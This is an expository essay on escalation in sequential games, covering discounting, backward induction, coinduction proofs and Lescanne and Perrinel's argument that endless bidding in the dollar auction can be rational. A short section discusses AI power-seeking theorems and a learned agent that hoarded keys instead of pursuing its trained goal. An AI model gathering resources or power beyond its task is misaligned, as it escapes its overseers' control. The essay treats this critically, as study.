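# Discounting, Infinite Horizons and Resource Escalation by Learned Agents

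## Sequential games, plans and discounting

In game theory, escalation means that rivals keep spending to outlast one another, with no step at which they must stop. Suppose two software agents take turns bidding for the same block of computing capacity. The agent that outlasts the other gets the capacity, both lose what they have bid, and no rule or budget forces them to stop. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2009) found that bidding can be rational in an endless version of the dollar auction, the classic game of this type, contrary to the usual view that rational agents cannot go on bidding forever. *A simple case of rationality of escalation* (2013) makes rationality part of the definition, describing escalation as the possibility that agents make rational decisions forever.

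Some AI researchers make a different argument, that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather money, hardware or influence because these help with nearly everything. This is accumulation, in which one agent builds up resources for later use, whether or not it has a rival. For example, an agent accumulates without escalating if it buys computing capacity ahead of need when no one else is bidding. Two agents escalate if they outbid each other until both have paid more than the capacity is worth, leaving each poorer than when it began. A reason to accumulate is therefore not necessarily a reason to escalate, though both depend on how much weight an agent gives to the distant future.

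### Plans and equilibrium

Game theorists model the bidding contest as a sequential game, also called an extensive game. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines such a game by four parts: the players, the possible complete sequences of moves, a rule that names who moves after each incomplete sequence, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences. Numerical payoffs usually represent the preferences. "Perfect information" means that every player sees all earlier moves. The sequences may be infinite, so the definition covers contests without a last move.

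A version with three moves is enough to show how these concepts relate. The capacity is worth 3 to each agent, and every bid costs 2. Agent A moves first, then agent B, then A again, and at each move the agent either bids or stops. If an agent stops, the other agent gets the capacity. If A bids at the third move, A wins it.

| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 0 | 3 |
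| A bids, B stops | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| A bids, B bids, A stops | −2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| A bids, B bids, A bids | 3 − 4 = −1 | −2 |

A strategy gives an action for every position at which the player moves, even positions that the strategy itself rules out. A's strategy must therefore include an action for the third move, even if it has A stop at the first. This differs from the everyday meaning of "strategy", and *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) explains why. Before choosing at the second move, B has to consider what A would do at the third, and the action in A's strategy for that move can represent B's belief about it. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player.

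Write σ for a profile, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy rᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone. The bidding game has one in which A stops at once because B plans to bid at the second move. A gets 0 and would lose money by bidding against that plan. B gets 3 and could not do better by changing plans. But B's plan is an empty threat. If A did bid, B would get 0 by stopping, while bidding would lead A to bid again and leave B with −2.

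Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. It applies the same inequality at every position in the game, even those play never reaches, and counts the payoffs from that position onward. B's bid at the second move does not satisfy the inequality.

When a game has a last move, backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria directly. The reasoning here starts with A's decision at the third move. A's earlier bid of 2 is lost whether or not it bids again, and a further 2 buys something worth 3, so A bids. At the second move, B foresees that bid and would get −2 from bidding and 0 from stopping, so B stops. At the first move, A foresees that B will stop and would get 1 from bidding and 0 from not bidding, so A bids. The equilibrium profile is "bid at the first move, bid at the third" for A and "stop" for B, and play ends after a single bid.

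If B has a fourth move, the result reverses. B would now bid at the end, so A would stop at the third move, so B could safely bid at the second, and A does best never to start. Whoever has the last move wins the capacity, and nobody bids more than once. *A simple case of rationality of escalation* criticizes theorists for using this kind of reasoning on the endless contest. They cut the game at some finite position, find that the only equilibrium of the shortened game is not to start, and apply that result to the endless one. The bidding game gives a reason to distrust this method, because the solution depends on where the game is cut. An endless contest has no last mover, and as Osborne points out, backward induction has no end to start from. Lescanne and Perrinel instead use coinduction, which proves a property of an endless structure by showing that each step preserves it.

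Backward induction predicts people's behavior poorly, even where it applies. In the centipede game, two players alternately choose to stop or to continue, and each choice to continue costs the mover $1 and gives the other player $2. Reasoning back from the last move implies that the first player should stop immediately. Osborne and Rubinstein report that people in experiments tend not to. They suggest that many players are embarrassed to take a dollar at the other's expense when both could gain much more, and that players will risk a dollar to find out how the opponent reasons.

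### Discounting and survival

The timing of payoffs made no difference in three moves, but in a long contest it matters a great deal. Let g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on be a player's payoffs at successive steps, with costs as negative numbers. The discounted sum is

g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + … = Σ δᵗgₜ,

where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a payoff's value by δ. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, and one fifty steps away for about half of 1%.

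Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, derives the present value of a constant payoff. Let z = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Multiplying by δ gives the same series without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). A payoff of c at every step is therefore worth c/(1 − δ), which is 10c at δ = 0.9 and 100c at δ = 0.99. An agent that gives up 2 at every second step forever has a discounted loss of 2/(1 − δ²), or about 10.5 at δ = 0.9, so even endless bidding leads to a finite loss in present terms. Theorists often multiply the whole sum by (1 − δ), which gives a discounted average in the same units as a single step's payoff.

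A discount factor can reflect the chance that a contest will end, even if the agent is not impatient. Suppose the contest survives each step with probability s, and nothing more is won or lost once it ends. A payoff gₜ due at step t then arrives with probability sᵗ. If the agent also discounts by δ, the payoff's expected discounted value is sᵗδᵗgₜ = (sδ)ᵗgₜ, so the effective discount factor is sδ. With δ = 0.99, a steady payoff of 1 per step is worth 100. If the contest also has a 5% chance of ending at each step, the effective factor drops to about 0.94 and the value of the steady payoff to about 17.

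Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state the equivalence for reinforcement learning, where agents are trained by reward and the discount factor is written γ. Every plan has the same value when discounted by γ in a safe environment as it has undiscounted in one where the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. This requires a risk-neutral agent, meaning one that cares only about the average payoff, and a risk of death that is constant, known and independent of the agent's actions. An agent that can spend resources to improve its chance of survival faces a different problem, because s depends on its choices.

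Uncertainty about the risk changes how an agent should discount. If the agent's beliefs about the rate of risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight on a payoff at time t is 1/(1 + kt) instead of a power of a fixed number. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. The longer the agent has survived, the more likely it is that the risk was always low, so the weights fall ever more slowly. With k = 0.05, a payoff at step 100 keeps a sixth of its value, compared with less than a hundredth if the risk is known to be 0.05. The hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so a steady payoff can have infinite expected value even though the agent is practically certain to die eventually. Fedus and colleagues restrict their analysis to problems in which the values stay finite.

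People can behave differently in repeated games even when the expected payoffs are the same. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, had subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one treatment, the game continued after every round with probability 0.75. In another, the first four rounds were guaranteed, with payoffs multiplied by 0.75 after each, and the random ending applied after that. For risk-neutral players, cooperation is an equilibrium under the same condition in both treatments. But subjects cooperated most when the ending was random from the start, and more of them defected throughout when discounting came first.

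### Four horizons

The horizon is how far ahead payoffs count. If the last step is known, δ can equal 1, because a finite list of payoffs has a finite total, and backward induction has a place to start. Slantchev shows that a known last round can prevent cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the last round, there is no later play to influence, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

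When the end is uncertain, the game continues after each step with probability s. The players never know in advance that a given step will be the last, so the unravelling has no final step to start from. This assumes that the game has no known maximum length. If both players know that the contest cannot outlast step 1,000, they can reason back from step 1,000 as before.

Endless play with discounting leads to the same arithmetic, with δ in place of s, and theorists often use one model for both. Cooperation can survive in these games. Suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. Continued cooperation has a discounted average payoff of 2. A player who defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. Defecting is no improvement when δ is at least 1/2, and the profile is then a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the game can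 also end by chance, the condition becomes sδ ≥ 1/2, so even patient players with a δ of 0.9 fail it when the game has only a 1/2 chance of surviving each round.

Ali (2011) observes in *Notes for Economics 200c* that without discounting (δ = 1), total payoffs in an endless game can be unbounded, and two plans with infinite totals cannot be ranked by their totals. One substitute is the average reward, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define in *Infinitely Repeated Games* as the limit of (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k as k grows. The average stays finite when payoffs are bounded, but no finite stretch of play affects it, so a contest can lower an agent's average only if it goes on forever. An agent that makes a thousand losing bids and then quits has an average reward of 0, the same as one that never bids.

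### A single agent

Accumulation needs no rival, and the literature on it mostly uses a one-player model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state, and the discount factor γ. A policy π picks an action in each state. Its value at state x is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on,

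V^π(x) = E[Σ γᵗR(xₜ)], with x₀ = x,

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value at any state. With finitely many states and actions, every reward function has at least one optimal policy.

If B's strategy in the bidding contest is fixed, A faces a Markov decision process in which B's replies are part of the environment. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is an optimal policy for the process that the other players' strategies create. B's replies must therefore also be optimal for B, which A's decision process alone does not require.

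The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as resources and survival, raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and does not accept that agents will pursue a means just because it is useful. Money would serve most people's aims, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

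The best-known formal results in this area are the power-seeking theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves them for optimal policies and leaves learned policies to future work. Training works from limited experience, so a learned agent may fall short of the best policy for its reward. It may also acquire a goal that agreed with the reward only in the training environment. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. No optimal policy for opening chests would accumulate keys in this way. The agent was also a very simple system, and Thorstad doubts that agents with much broader training would make such a crude mistake.

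## Proof by induction and proof by coinduction

The argument for rational escalation relies on coinduction, a proof method that Kozen and Silva (2012) describe in *Practical Coinduction* as still mysterious and unfamiliar to many. It is easiest to understand by comparing it with ordinary induction.

Induction starts from a base case. To prove that every finite list of moves has some property, we show that the empty list has it and that any list with the property keeps it when a move is added to the front. Every finite list can be built from the empty list by finitely many such additions, so the proof covers them all. Backward induction works the same way, with the ends of the game as base cases.

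An endless list has no such starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) describes a stream, or endless list, as a pair of a first item and another stream. Taking off the first item always leaves a stream, never an empty list. Because a stream can't be built up from nothing in finitely many steps, a proof about streams has to work from each stream's first item and the stream that remains.

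### Smallest and largest sets

Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, explains the difference using histories, which are lists of the choices made in a game. Each choice is ℓ (left) or r (right). Consider the equation

H = {empty history} ∪ ℓH ∪ rH,

where ℓH is the set of histories that consist of ℓ followed by a member of H. In words, a member of H is either empty or a choice followed by another member of H. At least four sets satisfy this equation:

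- the finite histories
- the finite histories and those that end in an unbroken run of ℓ's
- the finite histories and the endless ones with infinitely many ℓ's
- all histories, finite and endless

Each set contains the one listed before it. An inductive definition gives the smallest solution, here the finite histories, and a coinductive definition gives the largest. These are called the least and greatest fixed points because substituting either set into the right-hand side of the equation gives the same set back.

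Write F(X) for the right-hand side with X in place of H. A set X is closed under the rules if F(X) ⊆ X, meaning that anything the rules make from members of X is already in X. It is consistent with the rules if X ⊆ F(X), meaning that every member of X has a form that the rules allow, with its parts also in X. The least fixed point is the smallest closed set, and the greatest fixed point is the largest consistent one. Both exist whenever F is monotone, which means that enlarging X never removes anything from F(X). Each comes with a method of proof:

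- **Induction:** if F(P) ⊆ P, everything in the least fixed point is in P.
- **Coinduction:** if P ⊆ F(P), everything in P is in the greatest fixed point.

Induction thus shows that all members of an inductively defined set have a property, while coinduction shows that certain objects belong to a coinductively defined set. For example, if P contains only the endless history ℓℓℓ…, then P ⊆ F(P), because that history is ℓ followed by itself. The history therefore belongs to the largest solution. It does not belong to the smallest, because the set of finite histories is closed under the rules and does not contain it.

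According to Kozen and Silva's motto, a property holds by induction if there is a good reason for it to hold, and by coinduction if there is no good reason for it to fail. Trying to prove the coinductive step would reveal any reason for the property to fail.

### Zig and zag

Lescanne and Perrinel introduce coinductive proof with binary trees. A tree is either the empty tree, written ○ here, or has the form t · t′, with t as its left subtree and t′ as its right subtree. The definition is coinductive, so a tree can go on forever. They define two trees in terms of each other:

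zig = ○ · zag
zag = zig · ○

The only path from the top of zig that never ends goes right into zag, then left into another copy of zig, and so on.

They also define an infinite tree coinductively, as one whose left or right subtree is infinite. The proof that zig is infinite has three steps.

1. Assume that zig is infinite.
2. The left subtree of zag is zig, so zag is infinite.
3. The right subtree of zig is zag, so zig is infinite.

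The proof doesn't assume its conclusion, though it appears to. Step 2 applies the assumption to the copy of zig inside zag, two levels below the top, and step 3 draws a conclusion about the whole tree. The proof can also be restated with sets, without any assumption about zig. Let P be the set containing just zig and zag. Each has a subtree in P, since zig contains zag and zag contains zig. P is therefore consistent with the rule for "infinite", so both trees belong to the largest set consistent with that rule.

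The definition of "infinite" has to be coinductive because its rule has no base case. The empty set is closed under the rule, so on an inductive reading no tree would be infinite. On the coinductive reading, the infinite trees form the largest consistent set, which contains exactly the trees with an endless path. The empty tree cannot belong to a consistent set because it has no subtrees. Neither can ○ · ○, whose subtrees are both empty, and by induction neither can any other finite tree.

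### Limits on the assumption

The following proof is invalid. Assume that ○ · ○ is infinite. Then, by assumption, ○ · ○ is infinite. The conclusion is false, and the same argument would "prove" anything. The mistake is to apply the assumption to the whole tree. It may be applied only to a strict part, meaning a part left after opening the tree at least once. The mistake is easy to see in the set version, because if P contains only ○ · ○, its one member has no subtree in P.

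Lescanne and Perrinel checked their proofs with Coq, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs and checking each step). *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using coinduction* (Lescanne, 2009) explains that the user may apply the assumption only to strict parts, and that Coq rejects a finished proof that does otherwise.

Kozen and Silva add a second restriction. Once a proof has opened the object, it can use the assumption about what remains but must not examine the remainder any further. They give a looser rule that seems harmless and show that it fails. Suppose a theorist wants to prove that an agent that is active now will never be overdrawn. The looser rule has two requirements:

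- the agent is in credit at every active position
- if the claim is true at all the next positions, it is true at the present one

A counterexample like theirs needs only two positions. In one, the agent is active and in credit, and it can either stay there or move to the other, where it is inactive and overdrawn. The claim is false at the active position because one move leads to an overdraft. Yet the example meets both requirements. The active position is in credit. It is also one of its own next positions, so the claim is false at one of them, and the "if" condition in the second requirement is not satisfied. At the inactive position, the claim is trivially true.

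Kozen and Silva repair the rule by replacing the claim in the assumption with an unknown property X. The proof must then show, for any X, that if every active next position has X, then every next position has X. This fails in the example because nothing guarantees that the overdrawn position has X.

Coinduction also works only for properties that are greatest fixed points. Suppose both agents in an endless contest plan to bid at every move, and someone tries to prove by coinduction that play ends. They assume that play ends from the next position and infer that it ends from this one too. They apply the assumption only to a strict part of the play, and the inference is correct, but play never ends. Ending is an inductive property, so a proof of it must start from an actual end. The procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps putting off a task because it expects to do it later, has the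 same structure.

### Plans that end

To apply these ideas to games, Lescanne and Perrinel treat a strategy profile as a tree. Each point of the tree is either an end, with a payoff for each player, or a position, with a player to move, the choice that player's strategy makes, and a subprofile for each of the two possible choices. They then define two properties.

The property "leads to an end" is defined inductively. An end has the property, and a position has it if the subprofile chosen there has it. To prove that a position has the property, one follows the planned choices along a finite path to an end.

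"Always leads to an end" is coinductive. An end has the property, and a position has it if it leads to an end and both of its subprofiles have the property. The subprofile the player does not choose therefore matters as much as the one the player chooses. A profile with this property is called terminating. Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, call such profiles "strongly convergent" and state that they are exactly the profiles in which "leads to an end" holds at every position.

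Suppose the bidding contest from the previous section has no last move, and that A plans always to stop and B always to bid. Let Sₙ be the profile from A's nth move onward and Tₙ the profile from B's nth move onward. At Sₙ, A stops and play ends. At Tₙ, B bids, which leads to Sₙ₊₁, where A stops. So play ends within two moves from every position, which is the inductive part of the proof. For the coinductive part, let P contain every Sₙ, every Tₙ and all the ends. Every member of P leads to an end, and every subprofile of a member is also in P, so the profile is terminating. The proof does not use the payoffs.

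A few other plans for the same contest show how the two properties come apart.

| Plan | Ends from the first move? | Terminating? |
|---|---|---|
| A always stops, B always bids | Yes | Yes |
| A stops at its first move only, B always bids | Yes | No |
| A stops at its moves 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, B always bids | Yes | Yes |
| Both always bid | No | No |

Under any of the first three plans, A stops at once, so play looks the same. But if A bid by mistake at its first move under the second plan, the contest would never end. The third plan is terminating, but it sets no upper limit on the length of play. Starting from A's move 1,025, for example, A would bid 1,023 times before stopping at move 2,048. Play ends at the first planned stop it reaches, but a profile in this contest is terminating exactly when it includes infinitely many planned stops, since there must always be another one further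 on.

Lescanne and Perrinel require a subgame perfect equilibrium to be terminating because they assign no payoff to endless play, and a player can test a choice only by comparing the payoffs of the options. They argue that an agent modeled as a computer could not calculate a payoff for endless play, and that the running payoffs in the dollar auction have no limit that could serve as one. With discounting, however, endless play can have a well-defined payoff. For example, endless bidding at δ = 0.9 brings a loss of about 10.5. Leaving out this payoff is therefore a modeling choice that suits games without discounting, and coinduction does not require it.

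The choice between least and greatest fixed points also affects what counts as a deviation. In the 2009 paper, Lescanne gives an inductive definition, under which a player can change only finitely many choices in a plan, and a coinductive one, under which it can change infinitely many. Lescanne uses the inductive version, arguing that people can do only a finite amount of reasoning. Under that version, a player that plans to bid at every move cannot consider stopping at every move instead, because that would take infinitely many changes. This restriction matters little in the bidding contest, because a single planned stop ends the game once play reaches it.

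### The analogy with Weierstrass's function

Lescanne objects to solving an endless game by cutting it short, and supports the objection with a function that Karl Weierstrass published in 1872:

f(x) = Σ bⁿ cos(aⁿπx), with n running from 0 to infinity.

The sum of finitely many terms has a slope at every point, but for suitable a and b, such as a = 13 and b = 1/2, the infinite sum has no slope at any point. Lescanne also uses an example from number theory. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved in 2008 that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. They contain no infinite one, because a sequence that starts at a prime p and goes up in steps of d eventually reaches p + pd, which equals p(1 + d) and so is not prime.

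Both examples show that an infinite object can lack a property that every finite stage has, but other properties can carry over. Every finite sum of Weierstrass's terms is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, and the full function is also continuous because the later terms are small. With b = 1/2, all the terms from n = 10 onward add up to at most 0.002. Their slopes, however, grow. The maximum slope is about 420 million for the term n = 10 and increases by a factor of 6.5 with each further term.

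The effect of cutting a game short therefore depends on how much the steps after the cut can still contribute. If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the steps from N onward change a plan's discounted value by at most δᴺM/(1 − δ). The same kind of bound makes Weierstrass's function continuous. An assumption that limits the contribution of distant steps in this way is called a tail condition. The undiscounted dollar auction satisfies no tail condition because its bids grow without limit.

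Lescanne's examples show that cutting an infinite game short is an unreliable way to solve it, though the answer may still be right. In the 0,1 game, two players alternate, and whoever stops first gets 0 while the other gets 1. If the game is cut after A's move, backward induction has A always continue and leaves B indifferent. If it is cut after B's move, the roles are reversed. The two solutions agree only if both players always continue, in which case the infinite game never ends. But in an infinite version of the centipede game, the finite game's solution still holds. If A stops in round n, both players get 2n, and if B stops, A gets 2n − 1 and B gets 2n + 3. After the opening round, each player gets 1 more by stopping than by letting the other stop next. Lescanne proved by coinduction that stopping at every move is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and found no other.

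A second analogy, with Zeno's paradox, is less convincing. Each time Achilles reaches the point where the tortoise was, the tortoise has moved on. Lescanne says that induction shows only that Achilles is behind in each short race, and that the infinite race requires coinduction. But coinduction would also show that Achilles is behind at every stage. He overtakes the tortoise because the stages take less and less time and their total is finite, and neither method of proof shows how long the remaining stages take in total.

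### The theorist's reasoning and the agent's

Coinduction is a valid method for a theorist. Kozen and Silva prove that their repaired rule is sound, and Abramsky and Winschel do the same for a version designed for strategy profiles. Mechanical checking also helps, because intuition is a poor guide. Lescanne and Perrinel were at first convinced that stopping at every move was an equilibrium of the endless dollar auction, as it is in the finite one. They changed their minds only after failing to prove it in Coq, and then proved the opposite.

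A proof assistant checks the reasoning, though, not whether the model fits the situation. In the 2009 paper, Lescanne reported a Coq proof that stopping at every move is an equilibrium of the dollar auction. The two results do not contradict each other, because the payoffs differ. In the 2009 version, an agent that bids once more and then sees its rival stop gets the same payoff as if it had stopped instead of bidding, so it gains nothing by outlasting the rival.

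Lescanne and Perrinel make a separate claim that agents themselves reason coinductively. They say that people do so without knowing it, and use this to explain experiments in which participants carried the bidding very far in dollar auctions. They suggest that the participants saw no clear limit to the game and so treated it as endless. The experiments are consistent with this, but they recorded only bids, not the reasoning behind them. In the abstract of the 2009 paper, Lescanne calls such behavior rational "if one admits that human agents reason coinductively", but in the conclusion he drops the condition and asserts that people do reason this way in infinite games. The 2011 paper repeats the assertion and supposes that agents have coinduction, or rules of equal power, among their mental tools.

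The centipede game gives a reason to doubt Lescanne and Perrinel's suggestion that people in the dollar auction treat a long game as endless and reason coinductively. Coinduction supports stopping at every move of the endless centipede game, so people who reason this way should also stop early in a long finite one. In experiments with the finite game, however, people tend to continue. Those games have a last move, so they are not a direct test.

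A proof about a profile does not depend on how the agents came to follow it. For example, a theorist can prove by coinduction that a one-line program that bids whenever its turn comes will bid at every position, even though the program does no reasoning. To explain why an agent expects its rival to stop, a theorist needs a model of the agent's beliefs, which Abramsky and Winschel recommend for a full analysis of escalation.

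## The infinite dollar auction and the case that escalation is rational

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) described the auction that later writers took as the standard example of escalation. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay what it bid and gets nothing. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why bidding escalates, using two bidders who have reached 95 cents and $1. The lower bidder loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. If it bids, the other bidder faces the same choice with slightly more to lose.

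Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction with a large crowd at a party, when spirits are high. Lescanne (2014), in *Intelligent Escalation and the Principle of Relativity*, quotes his remark that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". Shubik set no upper limit on bids because he expected nothing of general interest to happen with one.

Lescanne and Perrinel study a version in which two agents, A and B, take turns bidding. Each bid adds a fixed amount b to what the agent has already paid. An agent that stops leaves the prize, worth v, to the other. With a prize of 100 cents and bids of 5 cents, the payoffs are as follows.

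| How the auction ends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at its first turn | 0 | 100 |
| B stops at its first turn | 95 | 0 |
| A stops at its second turn | −5 | 95 |
| B stops at its second turn | 90 | −5 |
| A stops after n bids by each agent | −5n | 100 − 5n |
| B stops after n + 1 bids by A and n by B | 95 − 5n | −5n |

From the 21st bid onward, the two agents have together paid more than the prize is worth. Yet the comparison that each agent faces never changes. If the rival is about to give up, one more bid leaves the agent 95 cents better off than stopping, however much it has already paid. If the rival is not about to give up, the bid adds 5 cents to the loss. (In Shubik's original rules a bidder must top the rival's bid, so overtaking costs two steps, or 10 cents. This changes the numbers but not the structure.)

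### Two one-sided equilibria

Lescanne and Perrinel proved that "A always bids, B always stops" is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and so is its mirror image, "A always stops, B always bids". In their framework, a profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- it is terminating
- the planned choice at its first position gives the mover at least as much as the other choice would
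- both of its subprofiles are subgame perfect equilibria

An end of the game qualifies automatically. The definition is coinductive, so the proof needs a set of profiles that is consistent with it.

Take the profile in which A always bids and B always stops. Let Pₙ be this profile from A's turn onward when each agent has made n bids, and Qₙ the profile from B's next turn onward. Let X contain every Pₙ, every Qₙ and all the ends. The proof has four steps.

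1. Every member of X is terminating, as the previous section showed for the mirror-image profile.
2. At Qₙ, B stops and ends with −nb. If B bid instead, A would bid again and B would stop at its next turn with −(n + 1)b. Stopping is better by b.
3. At Pₙ, A bids, B stops, and A ends with v − (n + 1)b. If A stopped instead, it would end with −nb. Bidding is at least as good exactly when v ≥ b.
4. Both subprofiles of any Pₙ or Qₙ are in X.

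X is therefore consistent with the definition, and every profile in it is a subgame perfect equilibrium, including P₀, the whole auction. Only step 3 depends on the value of the prize, which must be at least one bid.

The zig tree in the previous section contained an exact copy of itself, but here Pₙ₊₁ differs from Pₙ because both agents are one bid poorer. The proof still works because past payments appear on both sides of each comparison and cancel, so one calculation covers all values of n. The definition covers only one change of choice at a time, but Lescanne and Perrinel also prove that no agent can gain by any finite number of changes.

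"Both always stop" is not even a Nash equilibrium if the prize is worth more than one bid. A gets 0 under that profile, but would get v − b, or 95 cents in the example, by bidding once while B still stops. This contradicts the earlier theorists who reasoned from shortened auctions.

With the payoffs in the table, however, "both always stop" doesn't solve the shortened auctions either. As in the three-move bidding game, the agent with the last chance to bid uses it. Working backward from there, we find that this agent bids at every turn and the other always stops. Cutting the auction after A's turn gives the first equilibrium, and cutting it after B's turn gives the second. Each shortened auction therefore gives one true equilibrium of the infinite auction but misses the other.

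### Why there are no others

Abramsky and Winschel proved that these two profiles are the only subgame perfect equilibria of the endless auction in pure strategies, meaning strategies that never choose at random. The result requires v > b. Their published proof omits a case, but a second condition in their paper covers it, namely that an agent that will stop first does better to stop now than later. The argument below includes that case.

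An equilibrium must be terminating, so it contains infinitely many planned stops. Suppose both agents plan to stop somewhere. Then, when all the planned stops are listed in order, two consecutive stops must belong to different agents. Call the agent with the earlier of these two stops the first agent and the other the second.

If the second agent stops at its next turn, the first agent would gain v − b by bidding once more instead of stopping, because that bid would win the prize. If the second agent stops later, it plans to bid at least once before giving up, and its rival does not stop in between. It would save at least b by stopping at its next turn instead. In both cases an agent gains by changing a single choice, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

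One agent must therefore bid at every turn, and the other must stop infinitely often. If the agent that stops ever planned to bid before stopping, it would pay for bids that cannot win, so it must stop at every turn. This leaves only the two one-sided profiles. If v = b, the gain of v − b in the first case is zero, and there are other equilibria, including "both always stop".

In both equilibria the auction is over after one bid at most, so neither contains any escalation. But the theorem says nothing about agents that randomize. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analyze Shubik's original rules with random choices allowed. They find an equilibrium of the contest between the top two bidders in which the lower one raises with probability

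y = 1 − 2δ/v,

where δ here stands for the bid increment, not the discount factor. With 5-cent steps and a dollar prize, y is 0.9. The lower bidder pays 10 cents to overtake and then has a 10% chance of seeing the rival give up, which is worth exactly 10 cents. It is therefore indifferent between raising and quitting, and is willing to choose at random.

This equilibrium can produce long contests. In the most wasteful version for two bidders, the second bid comes with probability 0.95 and every later one with probability 0.9. The bidders together pay more than a dollar in about 37% of auctions, and the winner alone does so in about 13%. Their average total payment is exactly $1. Ødegaard and Zheng prove that no equilibrium has expected payments above the value of the prize, which they say refutes a conjecture of Shubik's. Lescanne and Perrinel read Shubik differently, and list him among the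 theorists who hold that the equilibrium is never to start bidding.

Ødegaard and Zheng also assign a payoff to endless play. An agent that bids forever pays without limit, so endless bidding is the worst possible result, and it has probability zero in their equilibria. With more than two bidders, other equilibria exist in which the lowest of three bidders keeps outbidding the leader until it has fallen too far behind.

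### From equilibrium to escalation

Lescanne's case that escalation is rational does not depend on random choices. It combines the two one-sided equilibria in the following way.

1. **The auction has no last step.** The 2014 slides state this as a belief. Escalation is possible among intelligent agents if they believe in a world of infinite resources.
2. **An agent acts rationally if its choice belongs to some subgame perfect equilibrium of the game that remains.**
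3. **At every turn there are two such equilibria.** The agent bids in one and stops in the other, so either choice is rational.
4. **Nothing makes the agents choose the same equilibrium.** A may follow "A always bids, B always stops" while B follows "A always stops, B always bids".
5. **Both agents then bid at every turn, and each bid is rational.** This is escalation.

Lescanne's 2011 paper gives a precise definition: a game has an escalation if it contains an endless sequence of positions, each directly following the one before, such that at every position some subgame perfect equilibrium has the mover choose the next position in the sequence. The equilibrium may differ from one position to the next. It follows directly from the two equilibria that the dollar auction has an escalation in this sense.

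When both agents always bid, the auction never ends, so this framework assigns it no payoff and the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is part of an equilibrium in which the other agent stops. A's plan to bid is a good reply to an agent that stops, but B keeps bidding too.

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2. To support it, *A simple case of rationality of escalation* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that players who share common knowledge of their rationality will follow backward induction in a finite game, along with Venanzio Capretta's extension of that theorem. Lescanne and Perrinel note that Joseph Halpern and Robert Stalnaker disagree with Aumann. Even if we accept the theorem, it gives premise 2 only limited support. A finite game usually has a single backward induction solution, so agents that follow backward induction play the same equilibrium.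 The endless auction has two equilibria, and an agent can act on one while its rival acts on the other. The agent then lacks the usual reason for playing an equilibrium strategy, which is that it is the best reply to what the others will do.

The argument would hold under a weaker standard, which counts an agent's choice as rational if it is the best reply to a reasonable belief about the rival. Game theorists call such choices rationalizable. Always bidding meets this standard because it is the best reply to a rival that always stops, and always stopping is the best reply to a rival that always bids. On this reading, Lescanne has shown that each agent's plan can be rational at the start of the auction, even though at least one agent must be wrong about the other.

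This also narrows his disagreement with the textbooks. The 2014 slides quote Martin Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* as an example of the orthodox error. Osborne writes that bidding far above a dollar is inconsistent with a subgame perfect equilibrium, because every participant can choose not to bid. For agents that don't randomize, Abramsky and Winschel's theorem supports Osborne's claim. The two sides still disagree about whether rational agents must end up in an equilibrium together, and coinduction can't settle that.

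### What the second bid reveals

Abramsky and Winschel object that the agents soon discover their mistake. An opening bid from A rules out the equilibrium "A always stops, B always bids", and a bid from B in reply rules out "A always bids, B always stops". There are no other equilibria, so after one round in which both agents bid, both know that they are not in an equilibrium. Abramsky and Winschel conclude that a full analysis of escalation should represent the agents' beliefs explicitly. They suggest using John Harsanyi's models, in which each player has a "type" that includes its beliefs about the other players' types.

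Lescanne could reply that a subgame perfect equilibrium also specifies what players do at positions that play should never reach. Under "A always bids, B always stops", a bid by B is a deviation, but the profile still has B stop at its next turn, so A can treat the bid as a slip and keep bidding. That explanation is reasonable after one unexpected bid but hard to believe after fifty.

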